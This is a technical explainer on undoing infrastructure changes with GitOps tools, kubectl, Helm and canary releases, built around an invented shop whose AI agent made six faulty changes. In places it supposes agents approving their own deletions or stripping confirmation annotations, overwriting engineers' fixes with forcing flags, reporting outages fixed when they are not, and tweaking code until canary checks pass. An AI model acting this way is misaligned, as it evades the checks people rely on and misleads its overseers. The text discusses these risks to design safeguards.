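Restoring the file recreates the object, which is usually enough for a Deployment. It may not be enough for a persistent volume claim, an application's request for disk storage. Depending on the storage settings, Kubernetes may have deleted the disk along with the claim, and the new claim would then get an empty disk.

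When a team enables pruning, Argo CD by default refuses an automated sync that would leave the application with no objects. This would block the sync if an agent emptied the folder, but not if it deleted 39 of 40 files. A team can also mark individual objects so that Argo CD never prunes them, or prunes them only after confirmation. Argo CD's documentation suggests requiring confirmation for namespaces, which Kubernetes uses to group objects.

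Requiring confirmation before a deletion offers less protection when an agent has broad access. An operator can confirm from the command line or by adding an annotation, a short text label, to the application, so an agent with the same permissions could approve a deletion it initiated. The setting that requires confirmation is also an annotation, usually in the manifest, so an agent that can edit the manifest can remove it.

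In Flux, a label exempts an object from pruning. Deleting the Kustomization object is a larger risk because, when pruning is on, Flux by default also deletes everything that object had applied. Flux's documentation for version 2.1 gives four steps for renaming the object: turning pruning off, checking that the change has reached the cluster, renaming the object, and turning pruning on again. An agent that renames things to make a repository more consistent could easily skip these steps. The command "flux diff kustomization" previews what Flux will change, and a team could require its output with every commit an agent proposes.

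### Reverting in Git and rolling back inside Argo CD

When a bad commit has reached production, the engineer can revert it in Git, and Argo CD applies the revert at the next check as it would any other commit. Git and the live system then both have the old version.

Argo CD also has its own rollback, which redeploys an earlier version from the application's history and leaves Git unchanged. An engineer must turn automated sync off before using it. The documentation gives no reason for this, but the two would conflict, because Git would still contain the bad version and automated sync would apply it again. Turning sync back on without reverting the commit should therefore bring the bad version back. The same conflict affects an engineer or agent that rolls back by any other direct route, such as the rollback command of Helm, a packaging tool for Kubernetes.

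Reverting in Git has some of the limits of reverting Terraform code. Some fields of a Kubernetes object cannot be changed after it is created, so a revert that changes one of them cannot update the object in place. Flux then reports a failure unless the team has turned on its "force" setting, which replaces the object. Flux's documentation advises using that setting only temporarily, because replacement can cause downtime.

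### Emergency fixes during an outage

During an outage, engineers often change the live system first and the code later, and the GitOps loop reverses the change in the meantime. Suppose checkout is failing under heavy traffic and an engineer doubles the number of replicas with kubectl. The site recovers, but a few minutes later Flux reduces the number again. An agent that made the same change could wrongly report the outage as fixed, since its command succeeded and its check straight afterwards showed a healthy site.

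The "Make it stop" section of GitLab's *Incident Response* runbook tells operators to suspend Flux for the affected service, make their changes, and resume Flux after the incident. It warns that other programs may still interfere, such as the one that adjusts how much memory each copy of an application gets.

Suspending Flux also stops new commits from reaching the cluster, so reverting the bad commit has no effect until Flux resumes. If somebody forgets to resume Flux, later drift goes uncorrected. When Flux resumes, it overwrites the emergency fix unless somebody has added it to Git.

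Argo CD users can turn off automated sync for the same purpose. However, if an application is one of many generated from a shared template, called an ApplicationSet, changing the setting on that application has no effect, and the team has to use a separate procedure. An agent that did not check the result could wrongly conclude that it had paused the loop.

### NSYNC: writing the live change into the code

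An emergency fix that should last has to go into the code, but engineers often don't get round to adding it. Changing the live system directly is quicker. Yang and colleagues explain that adding a label to a machine takes one request to the provider, whereas changing the code means finding the module that describes the machine and editing it in the right place. Their system NSYNC tries to write changes made outside the code into Terraform automatically. They call this "reconciliation", although in GitOps the word usually means changing the live system to match the code.

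NSYNC uses CloudTrail, which logs requests to the AWS API regardless of which tool sent them. The log can therefore show a new resource that Terraform has no record of.

NSYNC first removes read-only requests and failed retries. A language model then identifies the resource in each remaining request and labels the request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching it. Keyword matching would mislabel some requests. CreateTags, for example, updates an existing resource, and RunInstances, which might sound like an update, creates a virtual machine.

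NSYNC then applies fixed rules to reduce the list to the changes that lasted. If somebody created a resource and later changed its settings, NSYNC keeps only the creation and looks up the resource's details afterwards. If somebody attached a disk and then detached it, the two changes cancel out.

An agent then edits the Terraform code to match these changes. It uses a modified form of Terraform's plan that lists only the resources that differ, with their locations in the code. It also reviews its edits for unnecessary changes. When it finishes, it can record what it learned, such as the correct format for a setting, in a file for that project.

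Yang and colleagues tested NSYNC on 372 drift scenarios in five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most scenarios from AWS's own guides to routine operations. To create each one, they applied a changed configuration from a separate workspace, so the original project had no record of the change but the researchers knew the right answer. They counted a patch as correct if Terraform then planned only to import the new resources into its state file.

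NSYNC was tested against an agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and general tools for editing files and running commands. With three attempts per scenario, NSYNC produced at least one correct patch in 97% of cases and the plain agent in 71%. With one attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. NSYNC also used about a third fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

The single-attempt figure is the better guide to practical use, because the researchers used the known answer to pick the correct patch among three, and an engineer dealing with real drift doesn't have that answer. One patch in five was wrong, and the success rate ranged from 65% to 90% across projects. The tests used a model from early 2025, so a newer one might do better. But each test log contained only about eight to ten changes on average, while a busy company's log would mix the work of many people.

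The plain agent relied on Terraform's ordinary plan, which treats the code as correct. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes wrongly concluded that the way to fix the drift was to apply the existing code, which would have undone the live change it was supposed to record. On one project, removing the modified plan from NSYNC lowered its three-attempt success rate from 98% to 60%, about the same as the plain agent's 57%. An agent that reads an ordinary plan during an outage could similarly mistake an engineer's emergency fix for an error.

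NSYNC can't test its patches by applying them, because that would change the live infrastructure. It can check the syntax and preview the result, but an engineer still has to read the patch before anyone applies it.

That engineer also has to decide whether the change belongs in the code, because NSYNC treats every change it finds as wanted. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work. In the shop's case, NSYNC should find the request that opened the firewall and add the rule to the Terraform code. If nobody objected, Terraform would then recreate the rule whenever somebody removed it by hand. But a reviewer would at least see the rule in the proposed patch, whereas an ordinary Terraform plan would not have shown it.

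## Kubernetes rollout undo and Helm rollback

The Kubernetes command "kubectl rollout undo" can reverse the first of the shop agent's six changes, the new version of the checkout application. It restores only one part of one object, so whether the shop works afterwards depends on what else the agent changed.

Kubernetes runs applications as containers, which are running copies of images. An image packages a program with the libraries it needs. Kubernetes puts containers in Pods, usually with one application container in each. Each Deployment contains a Pod template, which lists the image to run, its environment variables, its memory limits and the names of any settings to load. The Deployment creates a ReplicaSet for each distinct template, and the ReplicaSet keeps a given number of identical Pods running. Kubernetes' *Deployments* explains that the ReplicaSet's name ends in a hash, a short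 code that Kubernetes computes from the template.

When somebody changes a Deployment's Pod template, Kubernetes starts a rollout. It creates a second ReplicaSet, adds Pods to it and removes Pods from the first. With three replicas and the default settings, it adds one new Pod at a time and removes an old one only when the new one is ready. Kubernetes keeps the old ReplicaSet after removing all its Pods. These empty ReplicaSets are the Deployment's history, and each holds the template of one earlier version, or revision.

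### What the undo command does

In version 0.28.4 of the kubectl source code (Kubernetes, 2016), `kubectl rollout undo` reads the revision numbers on the ReplicaSets and picks the second highest, unless the user names a revision with `--to-revision`. If the Deployment already has that revision's Pod template, the command skips the rollback and reports this. Otherwise it replaces the Deployment's whole Pod template with the stored one and copies back the revision's annotations, except a few that Kubernetes uses for bookkeeping. The changed template then triggers an ordinary rollout back to the chosen revision.

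Because the undo is a new rollout, the restored version gets a new revision number. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, going back from revision 3 to revision 2 produces revision 4. The faulty revision 3 is then the previous revision, so running the same command again should bring it back. An agent that runs the command, sees no improvement within a few seconds and tries again could redeploy the faulty version.

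Going back one revision may not be enough. If an agent makes four attempts at a fix and each changes the pod template, a plain undo returns to the third attempt. `kubectl rollout history` lists the revisions, but its change-cause column stays empty unless a person or tool fills in an annotation. A team could require its agents to record the task and the reason for the change in that annotation.

Kubernetes keeps ten old ReplicaSets for a Deployment by default. If an agent completes rollouts of eleven different versions in one session, the version from before the session drops out of the history. Setting the limit to zero removes the history and makes undo impossible. Deleting the Deployment normally deletes its ReplicaSets too, so `kubectl rollout undo` can't reverse a deletion.

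Engineers can undo several Deployments at once by selecting them by label. *Kubernetes deployment rollback with kubectl rollout undo* advises care with this in production, because every Deployment with the label goes back one revision, including those that nobody changed that day. Engineers can preview the undo with `--dry-run=server`, which sends the request without saving the result, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout undo*.

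`kubectl rollout undo` does not change the manifest file, so the next `kubectl apply` of the unedited file or the next GitOps sync deploys the faulty version again.

### What the undo command leaves alone

Anything outside the Pod template stays as the agent left it.

| Unchanged by the undo | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number of replicas | The count sits outside the template, so that people and autoscalers can change it without creating a revision |
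| ConfigMaps and Secrets, which hold settings and passwords | The template refers to them by name and has no copy of their contents |
| Services, which give Pods a stable address and pass requests to them | They are separate objects |
| Storage volumes | The template says which volume to attach, and the files on it stay as the last version wrote them |
| Custom resource definitions, which add new types of object to Kubernetes | They belong to the whole cluster, not to one Deployment |
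| Database contents | A Deployment's history has no record of rows or tables |

Undoing a Deployment can cause an outage if a Service no longer matches the restored Pods. Suppose the agent had also edited the checkout Service to send requests only to Pods labeled "version 42". Undoing the Deployment would bring back Pods labeled "version 41", and the Service would send them no requests.

Whether a rollout undo restores a setting depends on where its value is stored. If the shop's payment timeout is written in the Pod template as an environment variable, the undo restores the old value. If the template only names a ConfigMap that contains the timeout, the undo restores the name but leaves the new value in the ConfigMap.

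### An undo that fails on a new setting

Suppose the shop runs image checkout:41 as revision 7, with three replicas. The image expects PAYMENT_TIMEOUT, a value from a ConfigMap, to be a whole number of seconds. The new image, checkout:42, also accepts units such as "8s". Both receive the value as an environment variable when the container starts.

The first two commands below are the agent's, and the last two are the engineer's at 16:00.

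| Command | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl patch configmap checkout-settings -p '{"data":{"PAYMENT_TIMEOUT":"8s"}}'` | `configmap/checkout-settings patched` | The stored value changes from "30" to "8s", and running Pods keep the value they started with |
| `kubectl set image deployment/checkout checkout=checkout:42` | `deployment.apps/checkout image updated` | Three Pods start on image 42 with "8s", as revision 8 |
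| `kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout` | `deployment.apps/checkout rolled back` | One Pod starts on image 41, can't read "8s" as a number, and exits |
| `kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout` | `error: deployment "checkout" exceeded its progress deadline` | After ten minutes, Kubernetes reports that the rollout has stalled |

The undo command reported success, but the shop is still running image 42, the version the engineer wanted to remove. `kubectl get deployment` would show three of three Pods ready, because the Pods on image 42 are healthy, but the "up-to-date" column would show 1, which is the sign of trouble. According to the Kubernetes documentation, Kubernetes reports a stalled rollout but leaves any further action to people or other tools.

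Kubernetes keeps the three working Pods only if it detects that the new Pod is broken. Teams usually use a readiness probe for this, which regularly checks whether a Pod can take requests. Without a probe, Kubernetes by default treats a Pod as available as soon as its container is running. If image 41 took a few seconds to reach the faulty setting, Kubernetes could remove working Pods while their replacements crashed.

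A setting with the wrong meaning is harder to detect than one with the wrong format. If image 42 had measured the timeout in milliseconds and the agent had written "8000", image 41 would have read the value as 8,000 seconds. Image 41 would have started normally and Kubernetes would have reported a successful rollout, but the service could have waited more than two hours for the payment company.

To repair the shop, the engineer has to set the value back to "30". The crashed container should then start on its next retry, and the rollout should continue. But a ConfigMap has no revision history, and the agent's command contains only the new value, so the engineer has to find the old one in Git, a backup or someone's memory.

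### Giving each revision its own settings

The agent can avoid this problem by putting changed settings in a new ConfigMap instead of editing the existing one. It creates checkout-settings-v2 with the value "8s" and leaves checkout-settings-v1 unchanged. It then edits the Deployment's manifest so that the template names image 42 and checkout-settings-v2, and applies the file. When the engineer runs the undo command, Kubernetes restores the template that names image 41 and checkout-settings-v1. The old image starts with the value "30", and the status command reports `successfully rolled out`.

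The agent has to put both edits in the same revision. If it changed the ConfigMap name in one command and the image in another, it would create two revisions. A single undo would then return to the first, which pairs image 41 with the new settings and fails as before. Pausing the rollout, making both edits and resuming it also produces one revision. The engineer then has to check that the agent resumed it, because kubectl refuses to undo a paused Deployment.

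An agent can forget to choose a new name, so some teams let a tool choose it. Kustomize, which is part of kubectl, can add a hash of a ConfigMap's contents to the end of its name. Any change in the contents then produces a new name, and therefore a new revision. Teams can also mark a ConfigMap as immutable, which blocks edits to its contents, but an agent with permission to delete the ConfigMap can still replace it with another of the same name.

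Old ConfigMaps must be kept as long as the revisions that refer to them. If a GitOps tool prunes checkout-settings-v1 once it disappears from Git, an undo restores a template that refers to a missing object, and its Pods can't start. The same applies to Secrets. If a Secret holds a database password and the agent has also changed that password in the database, going back to the old Secret locks the application out.

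Helm charts often put a hash of the settings in an annotation on the Pod template while leaving the ConfigMap's name unchanged. This restarts the Pods whenever a setting changes, but a rollout undo restores only the old hash, and the ConfigMap still contains the new value.

### Helm releases and their history

Helm installs an application as a unit. Helm's packages, called charts, contain templates for all the manifests an application needs, and the user supplies values such as the image version or the number of replicas. Helm fills in the templates and sends the results to Kubernetes. An installed chart is called a release, and each upgrade or rollback creates a new numbered revision of the release.

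Since version 3, Helm has stored this history as Secrets in the release's namespace. According to CertQnA's *install upgrade rollback*, each revision has its own Secret, named, for example, `sh.helm.release.v1.my-app.v3`, which stores the completed manifests and the values in compressed form. A Helm revision therefore covers much more than a Deployment revision. If the shop's agent had changed both the image and the timeout through the chart, `helm rollback checkout 7` would have restored both.

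Like kubectl, Helm goes back one revision if the user names none, and it keeps ten revisions by default. The previous revision may be a failed one. HCL Software's *Helm Rollback Operation* tells operators to read the release's history first and choose a revision they know is stable. If the history limit is zero, Kubernetes keeps no old ReplicaSets, whereas Helm keeps every revision.

`helm uninstall` deletes a release's history along with the release unless the user adds `--keep-history`. An agent that uninstalls a broken release without this flag, planning to reinstall it, also deletes the revisions it could have rolled back to. Deleting the namespace destroys both the application and its release history.

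### How Helm computes a rollback

Helm's notes on version 3 give the example of a developer who accidentally scales a production Deployment from three replicas to zero, after which a colleague runs `helm rollback`. Helm 2 compared the manifest of the last release with the manifest it was returning to, found no difference, and left the site down. Helm 3 also checks the live object, so it detects that the replica count is zero instead of three and restores it.

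This comparison of the old manifest, the live object and the new manifest is called a three-way merge, and it also preserves some changes. In a second example, another program has added a container to the application's Pods, and Helm 3 leaves it in place because it isn't in either manifest. Similarly, a rollback should overwrite an agent's hand edit to a field that the chart sets, but keep an environment variable that the agent added and that isn't in the chart.

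Lesikov's *Helm v4* explains that the merge may also fail to remove a field that the manifests no longer contain, because Helm can't determine which resources an earlier release actually updated. This is most likely to matter after an upgrade that failed halfway.

Helm 4, released in November 2025 as Helm's first major version in six years, can use a different method, server-side apply, in which Kubernetes itself records which tool set each field. When Helm tries to change a field that another tool has set, Kubernetes reports a conflict, whereas earlier versions of Helm silently overwrote the other change, a Helm maintainer told The Stack. *v0.72.0 rc1 helm 4*, the release notes for another packaging tool, Zarf, describes such a conflict in one of Zarf's own charts, which set a replica count that an autoscaler also controlled.

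In the coffee example, a release that uses server-side apply should therefore stop with an error, because kubectl was the last tool to set the number of replicas. The operator can add `--force-conflicts` to overwrite that value. The error slows recovery during an outage, but it shows which fields somebody changed by hand, perhaps as an emergency fix. An agent that adds the flag whenever it sees the error can overwrite those changes without checking them.

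According to Helm, version 4 uses server-side apply by default only for new installations, and upgrades and rollbacks keep the method that the release used before. Two applications in one cluster can therefore respond differently to the same rollback command. An operator can set the method with `--server-side`.

Helm 4 renamed `--force` to `--force-replace`. According to the Helm 3 reference, the flag deletes and recreates an object if necessary. In Helm 4, it updates objects by replacing them. The old name still works, with a warning, so an agent that learned Helm from older examples can use it. Replacing a Deployment may cause a short interruption. Operators should check more carefully before forcing changes to anything that holds data.

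### Hooks, resource definitions and volumes in a Helm rollback

A Helm hook is a task that a chart runs at a set point, such as a database migration just before an upgrade. Rolling back to an earlier revision doesn't by itself reverse the migration. Helm runs the rollback hooks defined in the revision it is returning to, unless the operator adds `--no-hooks`. If revision 8 introduced both a migration and a hook to reverse it, a rollback to revision 7 won't run that hook, because revision 7 doesn't contain it.

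Helm installs the custom resource definitions in a chart's "crds" folder the first time and never updates or deletes them afterwards, so a rollback leaves them unchanged. Some charts put the definitions among their ordinary templates instead. If the new version added a definition that way, a rollback deletes it, and Kubernetes then deletes every object of that type in the cluster. An operator who only wanted the previous version of an application could lose a lot of data.

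A Helm rollback deletes any resource that is in the current revision but not in the target revision. This includes a persistent volume claim (a request for storage) that the new version added, unless the chart marks it to be kept. A volume present in both revisions keeps its files, including any that the new version rewrote in a format the old version can't read.

### Rollback on a failed upgrade

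Helm's `--rollback-on-failure` option, called `--atomic` before version 4, returns a release to its last successful revision if an upgrade fails. It is off by default, but it suits agents well because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the failure.

Helm detects a failed upgrade only from what Kubernetes reports, such as Pods that don't become ready in time. In the shop, the three Pods on image 42 started normally, so Helm would have recorded a successful upgrade while customers' payments failed. Helm will also undo the upgrade of a healthy application that takes longer than the timeout to start.

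Automatic rollback can also cause an unintended mismatch between an application and its database. If a hook migrates the database and the new Pods then fail to start, Helm restores the old version of the application, which now has to run against the changed database.

According to the Helm 4.3.1 reference, `helm rollback` by default waits only for hooks to finish, so it can succeed while the restored image is still crashing. With `--wait`, Helm waits until the objects are ready, for up to five minutes by default.

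### The release bundle

A complete application rollback would have to cover more than either tool does. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term release bundle for everything a deployment pipeline produces for one version: container image digests, deployment manifests, environment configuration, and markers showing which database migrations belong to it. Rolling back then means finding an earlier bundle and restoring every part of it.

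Somebody can later attach a tag such as checkout:41 to a different image, so a Deployment revision that refers to the tag may start the wrong program after an undo. An image digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it always identifies the same image, provided that the registry still stores it.

Burke and colleagues designed REBOUND to stop an attacker who controls a company's storage from presenting genuine but outdated data, for example to bring back a version with a known weakness. Earlier defences blocked every return to an older state, including the legitimate ones that operators need. REBOUND permits authorised rollbacks and records who made each one and why. It treats a rollback as a new version that points to the one it copies, and it marks old versions that are no longer eligible, so that the history shows the decision. Burke and colleagues contrast this with Kubernetes, which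 deletes old ReplicaSets.

REBOUND also commits the parts of a bundle together. During a rollback, its record either switches to the complete earlier bundle or stays unchanged, so it can never list the old image with the new settings. In tests with GitLab's deployment pipelines, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones.

This guarantee applies only to the record. The pipeline still has to redeploy the earlier version itself before REBOUND registers the result. An agent with permission to roll back could also choose a bad target, although the log would show that choice. STRATUS, a research system in which agents undo their own changes, instead keeps a stack of the actions to reverse.

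The migration marker is the part of the bundle that a pipeline can't simply restore. The marker for image 41 would record that this version needs the column that the agent dropped from the orders table. A rollback tool could compare the marker with the live database and warn the engineer before starting the old image, which may fail without the column, but the marker doesn't contain the column's data.

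## Blue-green and canary releases, and the traffic already served

A Kubernetes rollback has to start the old version again, and that can fail, as it did in the shop after the timeout changed format. Blue-green and canary releases keep the old version running for a while, so rolling back means sending requests to it again. This can end an outage in seconds, but it doesn't undo what the faulty version did with the requests it had already answered.

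### Two environments and a switch

In a blue-green deployment, the team runs two complete copies of the application, one serving users and the other idle. The team installs and tests the new version on the idle copy, then changes the router to send requests there. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software gradually, describes rollback in this arrangement as a trivial reversal of the router change.

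Google calls the copy that serves traffic "green", while AWS calls it "blue", so the colours can mislead. Anyone telling an agent to "switch back to blue" should also name the version.

AWS's *Amazon ECS blue/green service deployments workflow* describes how ECS, Amazon's service for running containers, starts the new version beside the old one, checks its health, optionally sends it test requests, and then moves all production traffic at once. Both versions keep running for a "bake time", during which AWS offers instant rollback. ECS then normally removes the old version, so going back means deploying it again.

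The main cost is that the team may pay for twice the machines while both copies run, so it has a reason to keep the bake time short. If the shop's agent had released the new checkout this way at 14:00 with a one-hour bake time, ECS would have removed the old copy about an hour before the first complaints arrived at 16:00.

A fault also reaches every user at once, and the team can judge the new version only by comparing the periods before and after the switch. Google considers such comparisons risky because traffic changes over time for other reasons. A Monday release, for example, may look worse than the weekend before it simply because people use the service differently on workdays.

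Tests on the idle copy can have real effects too. Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system might reach the card companies and charge customers.

### A small share of traffic first

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Google calls the part that receives the change the canary and the remainder the control. If the canary does well, the team raises its share, either in several stages or in one step to 100%, as AWS's *Amazon ECS canary deployments* describes. If it does badly, the team sends all traffic back to the old version, which is easy early in the release because the old version still has nearly all its machines.

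A canary needs fewer extra machines than a blue-green deployment but takes more time. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements. A team that releases 20 times in an eight-hour day therefore has at most 24 minutes for each canary. Several agents releasing changes to the same service would have to queue.

The smallest share of traffic a canary can receive depends on how the team divides traffic. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen describe the system they use at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders. At first it added one machine with the new version and one fresh machine with the old version for comparison, so a service that normally ran on two machines sent 25% of its traffic to untested code. CloudKitchens then moved the split into its load-balancing layer, which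 can send any percentage to the new version regardless of the number of machines.

A team that has put the new behaviour behind a switch can also turn off that one feature without moving traffic.

### How many requests a fault reaches

A simple product gives the number of requests that a faulty release harms:

harmed requests = traffic share × request rate × time until traffic is shifted back × failure rate

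The results below are for a service that receives 2,000 requests a second, with a fault that breaks 5% of them and a ten-minute delay before traffic moves back.

| Share on the new version | Requests it answers in 10 minutes | Harmed requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 600 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 1,200,000 | 60,000 |

The ten minutes include noticing the fault and deciding what to do, which usually take much longer than the switch. With a full release, the team would have to shift traffic back within six seconds to limit the harm to 600 requests. Dauginis and Chen calculate that, at 1,000 orders a minute, a 5% canary rolled back within three minutes could still affect 150 customers, which they consider far too many.

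A smaller share also makes rare faults harder to find. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the chance that *n* requests all avoid it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 requests. A 1% canary that receives 20 requests a second therefore needs 25 minutes for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once, while a full release needs 15 seconds. Either way, the fault has affected about three users by then. The canary limits further harm to about one more user every eight minutes, compared with 12 a minute under a full release.

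A single failure doesn't show that the new version is at fault. If the old version already fails one request in 1,000, a few extra failures among 30,000 requests will look like chance.

Canary releases are harder for small businesses because they have less traffic. The invented shop took 400 orders in two hours, so a 1% canary would receive two orders an hour. To have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that spoils one order in 20, the canary needs 59 orders, which would take about three hours even at a 10% share.

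### Automatic rollback triggers

People are slow to notice faults, so many teams let software shift the traffic back. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for thousands of services. Each health check combines a query that fetches a measurement such as the error rate, a threshold for passing or failing, and a rule for which release stages the check applies to. The release pipeline specifies which machines have the new version and which serve as the control. When a check fails, most of Meta's pipelines roll back, and some pause and call an engineer.

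The threshold can be a fixed limit, such as errors below 1%, or a comparison with the control over the same minutes. KL and colleagues find comparisons more useful in practice because daily and weekly swings in traffic affect both groups. CloudKitchens compares the canary with freshly started machines on the old version, because a program that has just started uses memory and caches differently from one that has run for days.

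A fixed success-rate threshold can be too lenient. A sample configuration from Argo Rollouts, a tool for gradual releases on Kubernetes, sends 20% of traffic to the new version, waits five minutes, measures the success rate once and continues if it is at least 95%. A version that breaks 5% of requests would pass about half the time. The configuration is only an illustration, but an agent setting up a release might well copy it.

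Measuring the whole service instead of the canary also hides faults. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, but the overall error rate is only 1%. AWS's *Accelerate software delivery with Amazon ECS* advises teams to set alarm thresholds that allow for the mix of old and new versions.

If the measuring window is longer than the canary, it can include errors from an unrelated event before the canary began. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged by errors per hour. Repeated checking can also cause false alarms. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of roughly 19% if someone looks at the accumulating data ten times and stops at the first bad result. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) presents a method, used by Netflix, whose false-alarm rate stays within the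 chosen limit however often the data is checked. A pipeline can therefore check continuously and stop a bad canary as soon as the test flags it.

Some rollback triggers turn off when an agent may need them most. AWS's *How CloudWatch alarms detect Amazon ECS deployment failures* explains that ECS can roll back a rolling update, which replaces machines gradually, when an alarm fires. If the alarm is already firing when the deployment starts, ECS ignores alarms for that whole deployment so that a team can release a fix during an outage. An agent that deploys its own fix in that situation gets no alarm-based rollback if the fix makes things worse. ECS can also miss an alarm if other software has used up the account's quota of alarm queries, and an agent that continuously queries the alarms to monitor its own release could contribute to that.

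### How well automated checks work

Engineers start ignoring checks that often fail for no reason. Over one year, Meta reduced the false-positive rate of its checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was too low by 0.5%. KL and colleagues don't publish the rate at which the checks missed bad releases, and making a check less sensitive can always reduce false alarms. Meta's engineers do test each proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, which guards against making checks too insensitive.

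CloudKitchens says that its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while canary releases rose by only 28%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the gain to better checks, including Fisher's exact test, which works well on small samples. They don't give the total number of releases, so the share that was bad is unknown. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* gives an older estimate from the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The companies reported all these figures about their own systems, and none comes from a controlled comparison.

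### A pipeline that breaks during the release

The pipeline that watches the canary can also crash. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that reads the success rate and crashes on a badly formatted timestamp. The pipeline records the deployment as failed and stops, although the new version is already receiving traffic. Anyone who reads the record, including an agent, would conclude that the old version is running.

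Qin and colleagues propose that after any such error the pipeline should attempt the rollback before writing the final record, which would be "rolled back" if the attempt worked and "failed" if it didn't. They tested this rule by injecting 1,200 faults into a pipeline that updates a robot arm's software. The record matched the live version in all 600 trials with the rule and in 200 of the 600 without it.

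Qin and colleagues acknowledge that most of that gap comes from the test's design, because the pipeline without the rule skipped the rollback. Agreement also doesn't guarantee recovery. In 200 of the 600 trials with the rule, the rollback failed and the new version stayed live, although the record showed this. The tests used a canary window of 0.3 seconds and didn't cover cases where the operating system kills the pipeline. An agent that sees "deployment failed" should still check which version is receiving traffic.

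Many pipelines cancel a run when a newer change arrives, so an agent that submits several corrections within a few minutes could interrupt its own deployments. In *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows*, a catalogue of design advice without measurements, Sousa and Correia (2026) advise exempting jobs with irreversible side effects from cancellation, because stopping a deployment halfway can do more damage than letting it finish. They also describe a fast lane for urgent fixes that skips the full pipeline, which could mean skipping the canary.

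### Fast, error-free and wrong

Health checks mostly measure whether the application answers and how quickly. Suppose the new checkout miscalculates a discount on one order in 20 and charges $5 too little. Each request still succeeds at normal speed, so the checks show no difference between the canary and the control, and the pipeline raises the canary's share of traffic to 100%.

Tracking the average order value wouldn't help much, because the fault lowers it by only 25 cents. If order values typically vary by $40 around the average, a standard test needs about 400,000 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The shop would need more than five months to collect them.

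Comparing individual responses works far better. Google describes copying live traffic to both versions, returning only the old version's responses to users, and comparing the two sets. One order that the two versions price differently would reveal the fault, and 59 orders would give a 95% chance of finding such an order. But the copied requests must not charge cards or write orders, which takes work to arrange in a checkout. Google also warns that the two versions can affect each other through a shared cache.

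Dauginis and Chen report two other kinds of fault that their canaries missed. If someone accidentally deletes an endpoint, one of the addresses where a service accepts requests, the canary has no measurements to compare with the old version's. After an incompatible change to a data format, the canary may show fewer errors than the control because only the new version can read the new data. CloudKitchens now also tracks business operations from end to end.

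Comparing a canary with its control also fails when a change harms both groups. The shop's agent dropped a column from a database that the old and new versions share, so both could break equally and the comparison would show no difference. For this reason, Google recommends using absolute limits alongside comparisons. Of the agent's six changes, only the new application version would normally go through a canary. The dropped column, the new load balancer and the deleted key affect every customer at once.

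Changes written by agents make these gaps more important. The shop's agent had instructions to speed up checkout. If it had removed a slow check for stolen cards, the canary would have looked like an improvement because it ran faster and produced fewer errors. A reviewer reading the code would be more likely to notice the missing check. An agent that keeps revising its code until the canary passes may also end up with a fault that the canary can't detect. Dauginis and Chen expect companies to want lighter safeguards as AI writes more code, and they offer canaries as one. Canaries work well against crashes and slowdowns, but they can't replace a reviewer who knows the correct price.

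### Failure rates of AI-assisted releases

The largest recent study gives some reassurance about visible failures. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google (2026) analysed 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026 at a large technology company. Developers reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. But the AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often, and reviewers left 1.9 times as many comments that authors had to resolve before submitting.

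These figures describe code that people had reviewed, so they are weak evidence about an agent that deploys unsupervised. Revert counts also include only faults that somebody noticed, and a wrong discount may go unnoticed for months. Tran and colleagues found that, over the year, computing use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written ones, and memory use about 8% more. A canary lasting a few minutes would probably miss such a gradual rise. The study is observational, and developers may have given AI different kinds of tasks.

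*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) is more pessimistic, but its results come from a simulation. In its model, AI-generated code raises a highly capable team's deployment failure rate from 1.8% to 3.2%. Failed deployments about double, from 0.31 to 0.63 a week, and recovery takes longer because each failed deployment contains more changes. If the model's assumptions hold, the team would have to halve the harm from each failure to keep its total harm constant, for instance by halving the canary's share of traffic.

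### What remains after traffic moves back

Switching traffic back leaves the new version's effects in place, and each kind needs its own remedy, if one exists.

| What the new version did | After traffic moves back | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Placed orders at the wrong price | The orders are still in the database | Correct them, or honour the price and accept the loss |
| Charged cards twice | Customers are still out of pocket | Refund them, though a refund won't reverse a bank's overdraft fee |
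| Sent wrong emails | Customers may have read them | Send a correction |
| Put events in a queue for other programs | Those programs continue to process them | Remove or correct the events still waiting, and compensate for the rest |
| Filled a cache with data in a new format | The old version may fail to read it | Delete the entries and let the cache refill |
| Wrote database rows in a new format | The old version may fail to read them | Convert them, or deploy a version that reads both formats |
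| Showed one customer another's details | The other customer has seen them | None, beyond telling those affected |

To make repairs, the shop has to know which effects came from the new version. If each order records the version that created it, one query can list the affected customers. Otherwise someone has to work this out from the logs, which is harder after a canary because both versions were taking orders at the same time. The number of cases to review grows with exposure, so the 1% canary in the earlier table would leave at most 600, and the full release at most 60,000.

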